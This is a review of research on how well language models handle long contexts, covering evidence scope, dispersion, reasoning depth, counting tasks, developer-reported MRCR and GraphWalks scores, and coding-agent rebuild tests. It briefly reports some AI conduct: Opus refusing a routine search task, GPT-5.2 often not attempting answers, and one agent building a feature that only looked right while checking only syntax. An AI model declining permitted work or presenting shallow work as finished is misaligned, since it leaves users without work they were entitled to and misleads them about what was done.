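The experiments so far mostly used text that researchers had made up, which let them add one fact or one stretch of filler at a time. Annual reports, novels and scientific papers are closer to what people actually give models, but they are harder to experiment on because a question that needs more evidence from a report may also involve harder calculations or more confusing tables.

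Qin and colleagues' benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They calculated evidence scope, evidence dispersion and reasoning depth for each question, and used statistics to estimate how much each factor matters.

### Calculating the three measures

Suppose a document has L tokens and the passages needed for an answer have S tokens in total. Let H be the number of tokens from the start of the first needed passage to the end of the last one. Then

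Scope = S / L

Dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is the share of the unneeded text that lies between the first and last needed passages. It is 0 if the needed passages form a single block and 1 if they begin at the first token and end at the last. Qin and colleagues measure depth by counting the steps on the longest path to the answer in a graph of the reasoning.

For example, the engineer might give the model a 1,000-token extract from the project file and ask who owns the service that login now needs. According to an amendment at tokens 841 to 900, login needs the staff directory, and the directory's entry at tokens 201 to 240 lists the directory's owner. These two passages total 100 tokens, so the scope is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Of the 900 tokens that are not evidence, 600 lie between the two passages, so the dispersion is 600/900, or 0.67. The depth is two, because the model has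 to identify the service from the amendment before it can look up the owner. If the amendment came straight after the directory's entry, dispersion would fall to 0, but scope and depth would stay the same.

The dispersion formula does not account for how evidence is arranged between the first and last passages. Two passages at opposite ends of a document have the same dispersion, 1, as fifty passages spread evenly from start to end.

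### Small effects in real documents

Qin and colleagues started with 323,040 questions and discarded those that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the document. If a source did not mark the evidence, they had the same model pick out relevant passages, and kept the question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly three times from those passages alone. This ensures the evidence is sufficient, but it may also remove the questions that require the hardest reasoning. The median document had 103,000 tokens, and the median scope was only 0.66 percent.

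GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B each answered every question three times. The table shows the estimated change in score when one property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile among questions from the same source, with the other properties, the source and the model held constant.

| Property | Change in score (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
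| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

Scope and depth therefore matter about as much as length. Byrnes would expect this, since a question can get harder without the text getting longer, but none of the effects is large.

Length also hurt performance more when the evidence was spread out. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowered performance by 1.13 points on questions with low dispersion and 2.01 points on questions with high dispersion. The difference of 0.88 points is statistically significant, but the abstract overstates it by claiming that performance "degrades sharply" when evidence is dispersed. Scope had a similar effect. The same increase in length lowered performance by 0.75 points when scope was low and 1.64 when it was high. For depth, the drops were 1.16 and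 1.82 points, but the interval for the difference included zero, so it is unclear whether longer documents make deep reasoning especially hard.

The true effect of depth may be larger than the table suggests. Depth measurements from the two models that drew the reasoning graphs were only moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.48), and measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller. In several sources, the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth were identical, so those sources counted as zero in the average. In the nine sources where depth varied more, the same comparison gave a loss of 3.02 points for depth and 2.12 for length.

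Even so, the three measures help little in predicting which questions a model will get wrong. Adding them to a prediction that already used the question's source, the model and the length reduced its error by only 0.58 percent. Knowing the source helped far more.

The effects also differed between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with broader scope, while the other three scored lower. Greater depth lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 2.78 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0.66. That fits the idea that larger models can handle longer chains, but these two models also come from different generations.

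Qin and colleagues also looked at combinations of the three measures. Questions that were above the median on all three, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below the average for their source and model. Questions that were high on only one measure, but extreme on that one, scored 2.8 points below. They conclude that moderate difficulties add up, but the first group has only 164 questions and the margins of error overlap. Questions with both high dispersion and high depth did worst, at 8.0 points below average. Most of these came from SciTrek, a benchmark about counting and comparing things across scientific papers. Without SciTrek, the gap was 2.3 points.

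These results are all observational, so questions with scattered evidence may be harder for reasons that none of the three measures captures. Qin and colleagues suggest testing for causation by changing the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed. Du and colleagues did this for simpler problems and found much larger losses in small models from 2024.

### Does it matter where the evidence is?

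*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another observational study, points more strongly to dispersion. It used 1,124 questions about PDF documents averaging 51 pages, and people marked the pages, regions and facts each answer required. Accuracy generally fell as the number of needed pages rose, but not at every step. It fell more clearly as the gaps between those pages widened and as the evidence split into more separate clusters.

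Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, moved similar material around deliberately. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for the only five consecutive "words" in alphabetical order. Then they made the search harder in several ways:

- In a simpler version, each of the five words only had to match a pattern, such as containing certain letters, so the model could check each word separately. Alphabetical order requires more computation because the model has to compare neighbours.
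- They asked for all matching runs, or for the longest alphabetical run. There was still only one right answer, but the model now had to rule out the rest of the list.
- They added decoys. In the pattern task, they changed a quarter of the words so that each met one of the five conditions. In the alphabetical task, they added eight runs with one middle pair swapped. In another version they split the list into 20 parts and placed an alphabetical run across each boundary, where it did not count.
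- They moved the eight near misses from random places to a cluster around the right answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers out of 100 trials. The first number in each cell is for high reasoning effort. The second is for no reasoning, except for Gemini, where it is for low effort.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern run | 87 / 53 | 95 / 96 | 93 / 91 |
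| All pattern runs | 99 / 90 | 93 / 93 | 59 / 20 |
| All pattern runs, with decoys | 7 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 5 |
| Alphabetical run | 97 / 25 | 62 / 2 | 43 / 45 |
| Longest alphabetical run | 23 / 5 | 12 / 0 | 2 / 15 |
| Alphabetical run, runs across boundaries | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Alphabetical run, scattered near misses | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Alphabetical run, clustered near misses | 98 / 30 | 70 / 5 | 64 / 5 |

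Opus's apparent improvement on the second task means little, because its misses on the first were all refusals. Otherwise, reasoning helped Opus and GPT-5.4 a great deal when they had to compare words, but hardly at all when there were scattered decoys.

Part of the reason is that the models could write at most 16,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and hitting that limit was the main cause of failure. When the limit was 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 found the alphabetical run 92 percent of the time, up from 62 percent. But when Jain and Velingker used shorter words, so that the same number of tokens held 60,000 words, its score fell to 10 percent even with the higher limit. So the amount of searching can matter a lot even when the token count stays the same.

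The collapse with near misses is harder to interpret. A random list of 26,000 words should already contain a few hundred runs of five with one middle pair out of order, so adding eight more should make little difference. Perhaps the planted runs stood out from the rest of the list, so the models found the target easily when it was the only planted run but mistook a decoy for it when there were several.

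The result was also much weaker in real text. Jain and Velingker repeated the alphabetical task with the words of actual documents and a target run of six to ten words. With high reasoning effort, Opus's score fell from 61 to 49 percent when near misses were scattered through the text, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 36 and Gemini's rose from 6 to 11. Clustering the near misses raised the three scores to 93, 68 and 56 percent, far above the scores without near misses. A cluster of almost alphabetical words stands out in ordinary text, so it probably helped the models find the target. Position clearly matters in these tests, but they don't separate the benefit of having evidence close together from the benefit of having its location marked.

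### Counting across the whole input

Some questions, such as how many services in the project file have no owner, require reading nearly all of the text rather than finding a few passages. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such questions.

Half of the benchmark consists of many short texts, such as app reviews or news items, each with a date and a user ID. The model must infer each text's category and then answer a question about all of them, such as which category is most common, or whether one became more common after a certain date. Most items have 40 to 90 tokens, so at 50 tokens each a 128,000-token input holds about 2,400. Counts that are slightly wrong earn partial credit. The score is multiplied by 0.75 for each unit of error, so an answer that is off by two gets about 0.56.

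The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and the model has to produce the same statistics from one or more transcripts of roughly 55,000 tokens each.

| Model | Short texts, 8,000 tokens | Short texts, 32,000 | Short texts, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
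|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

These losses are far larger than those in LURCH, where a typical question needs less than one percent of the document. To test whether models did badly because they misclassified texts, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct category next to each text. Scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain did not consistently grow with input length. The models evidently had more trouble selecting and tallying the relevant texts than classifying each one.

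This agrees with the theory and experiments of Tomlinson and colleagues, in which a model needs more written reasoning to count more items. Some models tested in *Oolong* reached their output limits before they finished this reasoning. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its limit before answering 64 percent of the questions about short texts, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 45 percent. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's attempts, 56 percent contained no answer. Setting GPT-5 nano to reason more helped with short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

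Other models often did not attempt an answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 percent of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent. GPT-5.2 answered 52.8 percent of its attempted questions correctly, compared with 44.5 percent for GPT-5, though it may have picked easier ones. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could count if it tried.

In the short texts, a longer input always contains more items to count, so the scores can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of items. The transcripts allow a rough comparison, because much of the talk in them is irrelevant to any given question. If only the number of relevant items mattered, models should do better on the transcripts than on short texts of the same length. GPT-5 instead scored slightly lower on the transcripts, with 58.7 at 55,000 tokens against 61.2 on 64,000 tokens of short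 texts, and 45.7 at 118,000 tokens against 46.4 at 128,000. Bertsch and colleagues take such similarities as a sign that coping with length is a problem in itself, but spotting a dice roll in a rambling conversation may also be harder than classifying a review.

Software could handle the short texts by asking a model about each one separately and adding up the results. Recursive language models can work roughly this way. The transcripts are harder to divide because players often return to an earlier event or change what happened. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a simple search tool instead of the full transcript, it scored 16 to 18 points lower.

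### Finding the facts, reading them and using them

With real documents, a wrong answer could mean that the model missed a passage, misread it, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers can narrow down the cause by doing part of the task for the model.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LooGLE v2*, did so with company reports. Their benchmark has 1,934 questions about legal cases, finance, game records and computer code, with inputs of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. GPT-4.1 had the best overall score of the ten main models, 59.2 percent. On the finance questions it scored 70.8 percent with the full reports and 93.3 percent when He and colleagues supplied only the key figures and formulas. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 57.0 to 96.8 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 from 48.3 to 96.0. (The paper's discussion describes the result the other way round, but its figures are clear.)

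These models could evidently do the arithmetic. But the figure for DeepSeek-R1 exaggerates its difficulty with long text, because it could process only 64,000 tokens and He and colleagues cut the middle out of anything longer, possibly removing numbers it needed. GPT-4.1 has a far larger window, so its loss of 22 points is a better guide. It lost 10 points on questions about a single financial measure and 39 on questions about trends over time. A trend requires several figures from different periods, and the reports contain many similar figures from other periods. The gap could therefore come from load, interference or length, and this comparison doesn't show which.

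Feng and colleagues divided the task into finer steps, giving four models first the right pages, then the right regions of those pages, and finally the correct facts in words. The right pages raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model. The regions added little, and the facts produced the largest gain for all four models. Given the facts, Sonnet answered 92.0 percent of the questions correctly. Misreading tables and charts was a major source of error, which better handling of long text would not directly fix.

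That seems to conflict with *Oolong*, where supplying the categories helped little. The difference may lie in how many facts each question requires. A *DocScope* question needs about five on average, so a model that reads them correctly has done most of the work. Even with the categories supplied, a model answering a question about 2,400 reviews still has a lot of counting to do.

### Where the labels mislead

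He and colleagues describe all their tasks as having long dependencies, meaning that they require connected evidence from across the text, but some need less. One type of question asks where an obstacle is in the computer game Crafter. A single step in which the player tries to move but stays in the same place is enough to identify the obstacle, so the load is small. The difficulty is that the log never uses the word "obstacle", much as the sentence about the museum in NoLiMa never mentions Helsinki. GPT-4.1 answered 42.6 percent of the questions about game environments correctly, but that score reflects its ability to recognise evidence more than its ability to combine it.

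He et al. tested longer chains by asking how many function calls connect two parts of a program, with 100 questions at each depth. As the depth rose from two to four, accuracy fell from 31 to 23 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30 to 20 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, and stayed at about 23 percent for GLM-4-9B. If these questions had four options, as the game questions did, guessing would score 25 percent. Models this close to guessing have little accuracy left to lose, so the test is weak evidence about how depth affects accuracy. The controlled experiments are more informative because they began with tasks the models could do.

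The evidence on model size is also mixed. In *LooGLE v2*, Llama 3.1 scored 24.2 percent overall with 8 billion parameters and 29.0 with 70 billion, while Qwen2.5 scored 35.0 with 32 billion and 33.8 with 72 billion. Any gains look small next to those Zhou and colleagues found on arithmetic problems, but the models could write only 512 tokens, so a larger model had little chance to benefit from longer reasoning. In *DocScope*, a Qwen3.5 model that uses all of its 27 billion parameters for each token scored 66.4 percent, while one that uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion for each token scored 63.8. Wang and Sun found a similar pattern when they tested resistance to interference.

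Feng and colleagues checked whether models that answered correctly had identified the right pages, regions and facts. GPT-5.4 did best by this standard, but only 29 percent of its correct answers came with complete evidence, and for 19 percent the evidence was entirely unreliable. In some of these failures, the model may have found the right table but drawn the box around it badly. In others, it may have reached the right answer from part of the evidence, or by luck. A benchmark that scores only answers would count those cases as successful reasoning over the whole document.

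## Scores of successive frontier models

Most of the studies so far tested one set of models at one time, so they show little about how fast new releases are improving. Developers' announcements from April 2025 to November 2026 repeatedly report scores on two tests, MRCR and GraphWalks, and these scores come closer to a running record. The record has gaps because developers choose which scores to publish, and they usually run the tests themselves.

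### Two tests that developers report

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model can repeat one particular reply from a long conversation in which the user made the same request several times. Suppose a user asks for a poem about tapirs, then a short story about tapirs, a poem about frogs, and another poem about tapirs. If the user then asks for the second poem about tapirs, the model has to reproduce its fourth reply. The story and the frog poem are distractors.

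OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* describes a version of the test with two, four or eight identical requests hidden among many others. The load is small, since the model needs only a running count and one reply, but interference is high. A model that found both tapir poems and picked one at random would score about 50 percent. With eight poems, the score would be about 12.5 percent, or slightly more if partial matches earn credit.

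GraphWalks fills the input with a list of one-way links between nodes, which have random-looking names. The model has to find every node that is a given number of steps from a starting point. A tiny example with letters might look like this:

D → C, A → B, E → F, B → C, A → D, B → E

To find the nodes two steps from A, a reader first finds that A leads to B and D. B leads to C and E, and D leads to C, so the answer is C and E. But D → C comes first in the list, before the reader knows that D matters. OpenAI points out that one read-through is enough in principle for MRCR but not for GraphWalks, which requires more linked steps. The engineer's question about restarting services is similar, because she has to read one entry to learn which others matter.

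A second version of GraphWalks asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link to it. C's parents are D and B. The model can check each link separately, so it has no chain to follow. Yet in inputs under 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 58.0 percent on parents and 61.7 percent on the step-by-step search. In longer inputs, it scored 25.0 percent on parents and 19.0 percent on the search. Much of the model's difficulty may have been in collecting every match without a mistake, rather than in following the chain.

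### MRCR from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra

The scores for GPT-4.1 and earlier models come from OpenAI, as do those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The others are second-hand. The GPT-5 score comes from LLM Stats' leaderboard, *OpenAI-MRCR*. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) copied the Gemini scores from Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro. The Claude scores come from a news site, Aigazine, and GPT-5.5's come from a marketing agency, Digital Applied (2026).

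Only scores in the same group are for the same number of items and about the same length. A dash means the source gives no reasoning setting.

| Test | Model | Release | Reasoning | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 items, 128,000 tokens** | GPT-4o | November 2024 | None | 31.9 |
| | o1 | December 2024 | High | 22.1 |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | None | 38.5 |
| | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | 57.2 |
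| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 95.2 |
| **Version 2, 8 items, up to 128,000** | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | – | 58.0 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 77.0 |
| **Version 2, 8 items, 1 million** | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | – | 16.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 26.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 78.3 |
| **Version 2, 8 items, 256,000 to 512,000** | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Best of any | 91.5 |
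| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Best of any | 100.0 |
| **Version 2, 8 items, 512,000 to 1 million** | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 74.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Best of any | 73.8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Best of any | 96.3 |

Some comparisons are inexact even within a group. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* says that Google's 128,000-token score covers all lengths up to that point, while its million-token score is for that length alone. OpenAI's longest group averages results from 512,000 tokens upwards, which should be easier than a full million. Google and OpenAI may also use different conversations. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns blank when it published Astra's MRCR scores, so its table can't be used to compare companies.

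The improvement is still too large for such differences to explain. GPT-4.1 scored 57.2 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from finding both replies and guessing between them. At a million tokens it scored 46.3 percent, which is below that baseline, though OpenAI called it strong performance. The Decoder noted that its accuracy was about 80 percent on short inputs. Four months later, GPT-5 was right nearly every time at 128,000 tokens. On the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.4 percent at a million tokens, not far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight candidates. Astra now makes few mistakes at similar lengths.

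If the pass mark is 90 percent, Astra's effective context length on this task is roughly its whole window. Willison suggested that OpenAI might have solved one of the field's ongoing challenges. Even if it has not, this test is now much less informative, because later models cannot improve on a score of 100 percent. The simpler needle test had already reached that point by April 2025, when GPT-4.1 found a single hidden fact anywhere in a million tokens.

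### Windows stopped growing while scores rose

When Google replaced Gemini 1.0 with Gemini 1.5, the input limit grew 34-fold, from 30,720 tokens to 1,048,576, but the ability to use those tokens lagged behind. In January 2025, nearly a year later, Willison quoted Paul Gauthier, developer of the coding tool Aider, as saying that every model seemed to get confused above about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens.

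Since then the pattern has reversed. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). That is only 0.2 percent more than GPT-4.1 had 19 months earlier. Between the two, OpenAI released a flagship model, GPT-5.2, with a smaller window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2.

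Nearly all the recent progress on MRCR comes from better use of a window of about the same size. This weakens the pessimistic view that developers kept advertising larger windows while models stayed equally bad at using them.

### Searches improved later than retrieval

Fewer GraphWalks scores are available, and those for models released after GPT-4.1 come from LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

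| Test | Model | Release | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step-by-step search, under 128,000 tokens** | GPT-4o | November 2024 | 41.7 |
| | o1, high reasoning | December 2024 | 62.0 |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 72.3 |
| | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 61.7 |
| **Step-by-step search, over 128,000 tokens** | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 19.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 61.5 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 80.0 |
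| | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 45.4 |
| **Type of search not given, 256,000 to 1 million** | Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 95.2 |

Longer inputs lower GPT-4.1's score far more on this test than on MRCR. Its two-item MRCR score fell by about a fifth between 128,000 tokens and a million, while its graph-search score fell by more than two-thirds from the shorter inputs to the longer ones. Length is only part of the reason, because the graph fills the input. A longer input therefore also contains more links to search, which probably increases the load.

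A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 percent on eight-item MRCR above 512,000 tokens and 45.4 percent on long searches that required following links. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 and 61.5 percent on the same tests. Both models scored lower on the searches, but the two tests use different scoring, so the size of the gaps means little.

Gemini 4 Neon's 95.2 percent on GraphWalks suggests that searching lagged behind retrieval by months rather than years. GPT-5 nearly solved two-item MRCR in August 2025, Astra nearly solved the eight-item version in September 2026, and Neon came close to solving GraphWalks two months later. The GraphWalks result is a single score from Google, and if Google averaged the searches with the easier questions about parents, Neon compares less favourably with earlier models. OpenAI, which created GraphWalks, gave no score for it in Astra's launch announcement.

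### Independent tests give a less tidy picture

At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 nearly solved two-item MRCR but scored below 50 percent on the *Oolong* questions about tallying short texts. Gemini 3 Pro, released three months later, did better on those questions. GPT-5.2, released later still, did worse than both, partly because it often did not attempt an answer. A newer model can therefore do worse on a long-context test for reasons that have little to do with its memory for the text.

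The developers' two favourite tests hardly measure some skills, such as spotting omissions. AbsenceBench (2025), which Willison describes, gives a model a text and a copy with pieces removed, then asks what is missing. An engineer might compare last year's project file with this year's in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest average Willison lists, 71.2 percent, and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3 percent. On sets of code changes, they scored 30.9 and 36.2 percent respectively. The paper suggests that attention may cause the low scores, since a model can attend to something in the text but not to a gap.

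Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models, lists a score of 81 percent for GPT-6 Astra on an independent test of long-context reasoning. That is a good score, though well below Astra's results on MRCR, and a single score is not enough to establish a trend.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Even when the test stays the same, successive models differ in several ways at once. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed to its MRCR scores. The announcement also does not give the amount of computation used, which Ruthenis predicts will rise steeply.

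The launch of GPT-4.1 comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because OpenAI released three versions on the same day. Between 128,000 tokens and a million, the full model lost 19 percent of its two-item MRCR score, GPT-4.1 mini lost 29 percent and GPT-4.1 nano lost 67 percent. If mini and nano have fewer parameters, as their names suggest, size helped limit the loss, although the three versions may also differ in training. Zhou and colleagues found almost no such benefit from size on their arithmetic problems. On the step-by-step search, the full and mini versions had identical scores for inputs under 128,000 tokens.

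Training for a particular skill may matter as much. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as a large, compute-intensive model, beat GPT-4.1 by about 11 points on GraphWalks but trailed it by 19 on MRCR. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to notice relevant text and ignore distractors across the whole window, which is close to what MRCR measures. Such training could help a model tell similar items apart in real files, such as billing and billing-test, or it could help only with test tasks such as finding the third poem about tapirs. MRCR scores alone cannot distinguish between the two, and since OpenAI published the test, any developer can generate similar conversations for training.

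Differences in reasoning also make the scores harder to compare. With high reasoning effort, o1 beat GPT-4o by 20 points on GraphWalks but scored 10 points lower on MRCR. In the LLM Stats table, the version of the open model MiniMax M1 with a reasoning budget of 80,000 tokens scored 73.4 percent on two-item MRCR, while the version with half that budget scored 76.1 percent. Longer reasoning evidently did not guarantee better retrieval in 2025. OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning effort for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two may have used different amounts of reasoning.

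Outsiders can no longer test the newest models with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's interface for GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to disable it, according to TrustList, and TecAdmin notes that Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons. Any comparison of these models with GPT-4.1, which answers directly, therefore combines the effects of better weights and more computation at answer time.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. In December 2023, as Willison recorded, Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's accuracy on a needle-style test from 27 to 98 percent without changing the weights, by starting the model's answer with a phrase about the most relevant sentence in the context. Launch announcements seldom give the full prompts, so some of the differences between companies' scores may come from how well each company prompts its own model.

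### Gradual or sudden?

Scores mostly move in jumps from one release to the next. OpenAI's rose from 57.2 to 95.2 percent on the two-item test in four months. On the longest eight-item test, they did not change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose 22 points with Astra. Aigazine reports that Claude's score rose from about 18.5 percent in an earlier model to 78.3 percent in Opus 4.6. Digital Applied places the newer Opus 4.7 behind GPT-5.5's 74.0 percent, so Claude's score may then have fallen, though the two sites may be citing different versions of the test.

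Gradual improvement in the models could produce these jumps. If a question takes 20 look-ups and a single error makes the answer wrong, raising the accuracy of each look-up from 95 to 99 percent raises the score from 36 to 82 percent. But there are too few comparable scores from each company to rule out a breakthrough.

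## Coding agents and other long-running work

In MRCR and GraphWalks, a model gets all its text at the start and gives one answer. A coding agent starts with a short instruction and gathers its own context over hundreds of steps by opening files, running programs and reading the results. It may fail because it mishandles what is in its context window, or because it never looked at something that mattered. Its success also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and controls what stays in the window.

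### Restoring features that depend on one another

*ProgramDistill* comes close to raising the load step by step in real software. It starts with 26 working web applications, including copies of the planning tools Trello and Jira. GPT-5.6 Sol explores each application in a browser, recording the actions it takes and what should appear on the screen afterwards. In one Trello copy, one recording sets up an account, the next creates a board with some cards, and a third opens a card for editing. Each recording works only if the ones before it have run.

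The model then deletes the code behind one feature. The deletion becomes a task only if the application still starts, the earlier recordings still run and the recording of the deleted feature fails. Harder tasks combine several deletions along one chain. Restoration depth is the number of deleted features, so deleting both card creation and card editing gives a depth of two. Restoring the deleted code must make the whole chain run again, so every task has a solution.

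An agent gets the damaged application, a short description of what is missing, and a browser view of the intact original, whose code it cannot see. It succeeds only if the entire chain runs on its repaired version.

GPT-6 Astra restored every feature at depth 1 but completed only 64 percent of the tasks at depth 8. Claude Opus 5 fell from 96 to 32 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol from 92 to 32. The average for all nine models fell from 83.4 to 23.1 percent. Depth 8 had only 25 tasks, so Astra's true success rate there could be from about 45 to 80 percent.

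Much of this fall could come from having more chances to fail. If Opus restored each of eight features 96 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 72 percent of the depth-8 tasks. The same calculation gives 51 percent for Sol and an average of at least 33 percent across all nine models. Repeated chances to fail could therefore explain up to 50 of the 60 points the average lost. The rest may come from trouble making the features work together, or from the features in long chains being harder to restore.

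### Longer prompts or harder repairs?

Deeper tasks also led to longer prompts, with the median rising from 47,500 tokens at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8. Most of that growth had happened by depth 4, but success kept falling afterwards. An appendix to *ProgramDistill* groups the runs of all nine models by average prompt size. The table gives the success rate for each group.

| Average prompt (tokens) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
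|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 82.6 | 77.1 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 24.2 |
| 80,000 to 120,000 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 39.5 | 30.1 | 22.5 |
| 120,000 to 200,000 | 54.5 | 68.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

Success fell by 58, 55 and 31 points in the three groups, so longer prompts cannot fully explain the drop. At depth 8, prompt size made almost no difference. Among runs at the same depth, prompt size correlated only weakly with success (−0.20 to −0.05). Among attempts at the same task, longer prompts were associated with slightly more success (+0.11).

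The comparison is imperfect because prompt size depends partly on how an agent chooses to work, and some models may be more common in one group than another. The harness also dropped older exchanges once the history passed 150,000 tokens, although agents could reopen saved copies of what they had seen. Runs at depth 8 took twice as many steps as runs at depth 1, so they may have lost more of their history even when their average prompts were the same size. The appendix therefore gives stronger evidence against prompt length as the cause than against forgetting. *ProgramDistill* also can't show how well agents work with a nearly full window, because the harness kept prompts far below a million tokens.

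### What the agents never looked at

Perhaps the agents observed too little. Between depth 1 and depth 8, the number of steps they spent looking at the original application fell from 34.6 to 8.5 per missing feature, and the number they spent checking their own version fell from 27.7 to 6.8. Astra, the most successful model, checked its own version about twice as often as any other model and made the fewest edits.

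A model can't combine facts it has never seen, so observing too little would be a different problem from using context poorly. But looking less often per feature may be harmless, since one screen can show several features. An agent might also stop looking because it has lost track of what it has checked, which would be a failure to manage complexity. Researchers could test this by giving agents a checklist of every screen and action to inspect. If most of the fall disappeared, too little observation would be the likely cause.

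*ProgramDistill* provides some evidence on this from a harder test, in which agents rebuilt 12 applications almost from scratch. The table shows the percentage of individual features that worked and the percentage of workflows in which a whole chain of features worked.

| Model | Individual features | Whole workflows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.0 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.4 | 21.1 |

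Astra then classified the 977 failures on individual features. In 59.2 percent of them, the agent had never seen the feature in the original. In 27.9 percent, it had seen the feature but built something that gave a wrong result, led to the wrong page or stored the wrong data. Sol, for instance, built a report editor that looked right but did not save changes, and its final checks covered only the code's syntax. Most of the remaining features had the wrong appearance or labels.

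So most of these failures happened because the agent observed too little, but about two in five happened after it had seen the feature. More observation is not always enough either, because Opus received more than four times as many browser readings as Astra and still rebuilt less.

Astra's score on whole workflows ranged from 81.8 percent for an email application to 5.9 percent for Baserow, a database tool. *ProgramDistill* suggests that the email application is easier because it repeats a few operations on messages, while Baserow lets users define their own tables, and many parts of the program have to stay consistent with those tables. That explanation would fit Byrnes's emphasis on interconnected detail, but the applications differ in many other ways.

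### What a time horizon measures

Greenblatt's case that models are getting better at using context relies on the growing length of the tasks they can finish. METR measures this as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results. In the simplest version,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). If β is 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of only about 3 hours. Both figures are times for a person, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

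In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and measuring it requires many tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. METR (2026) expanded its tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

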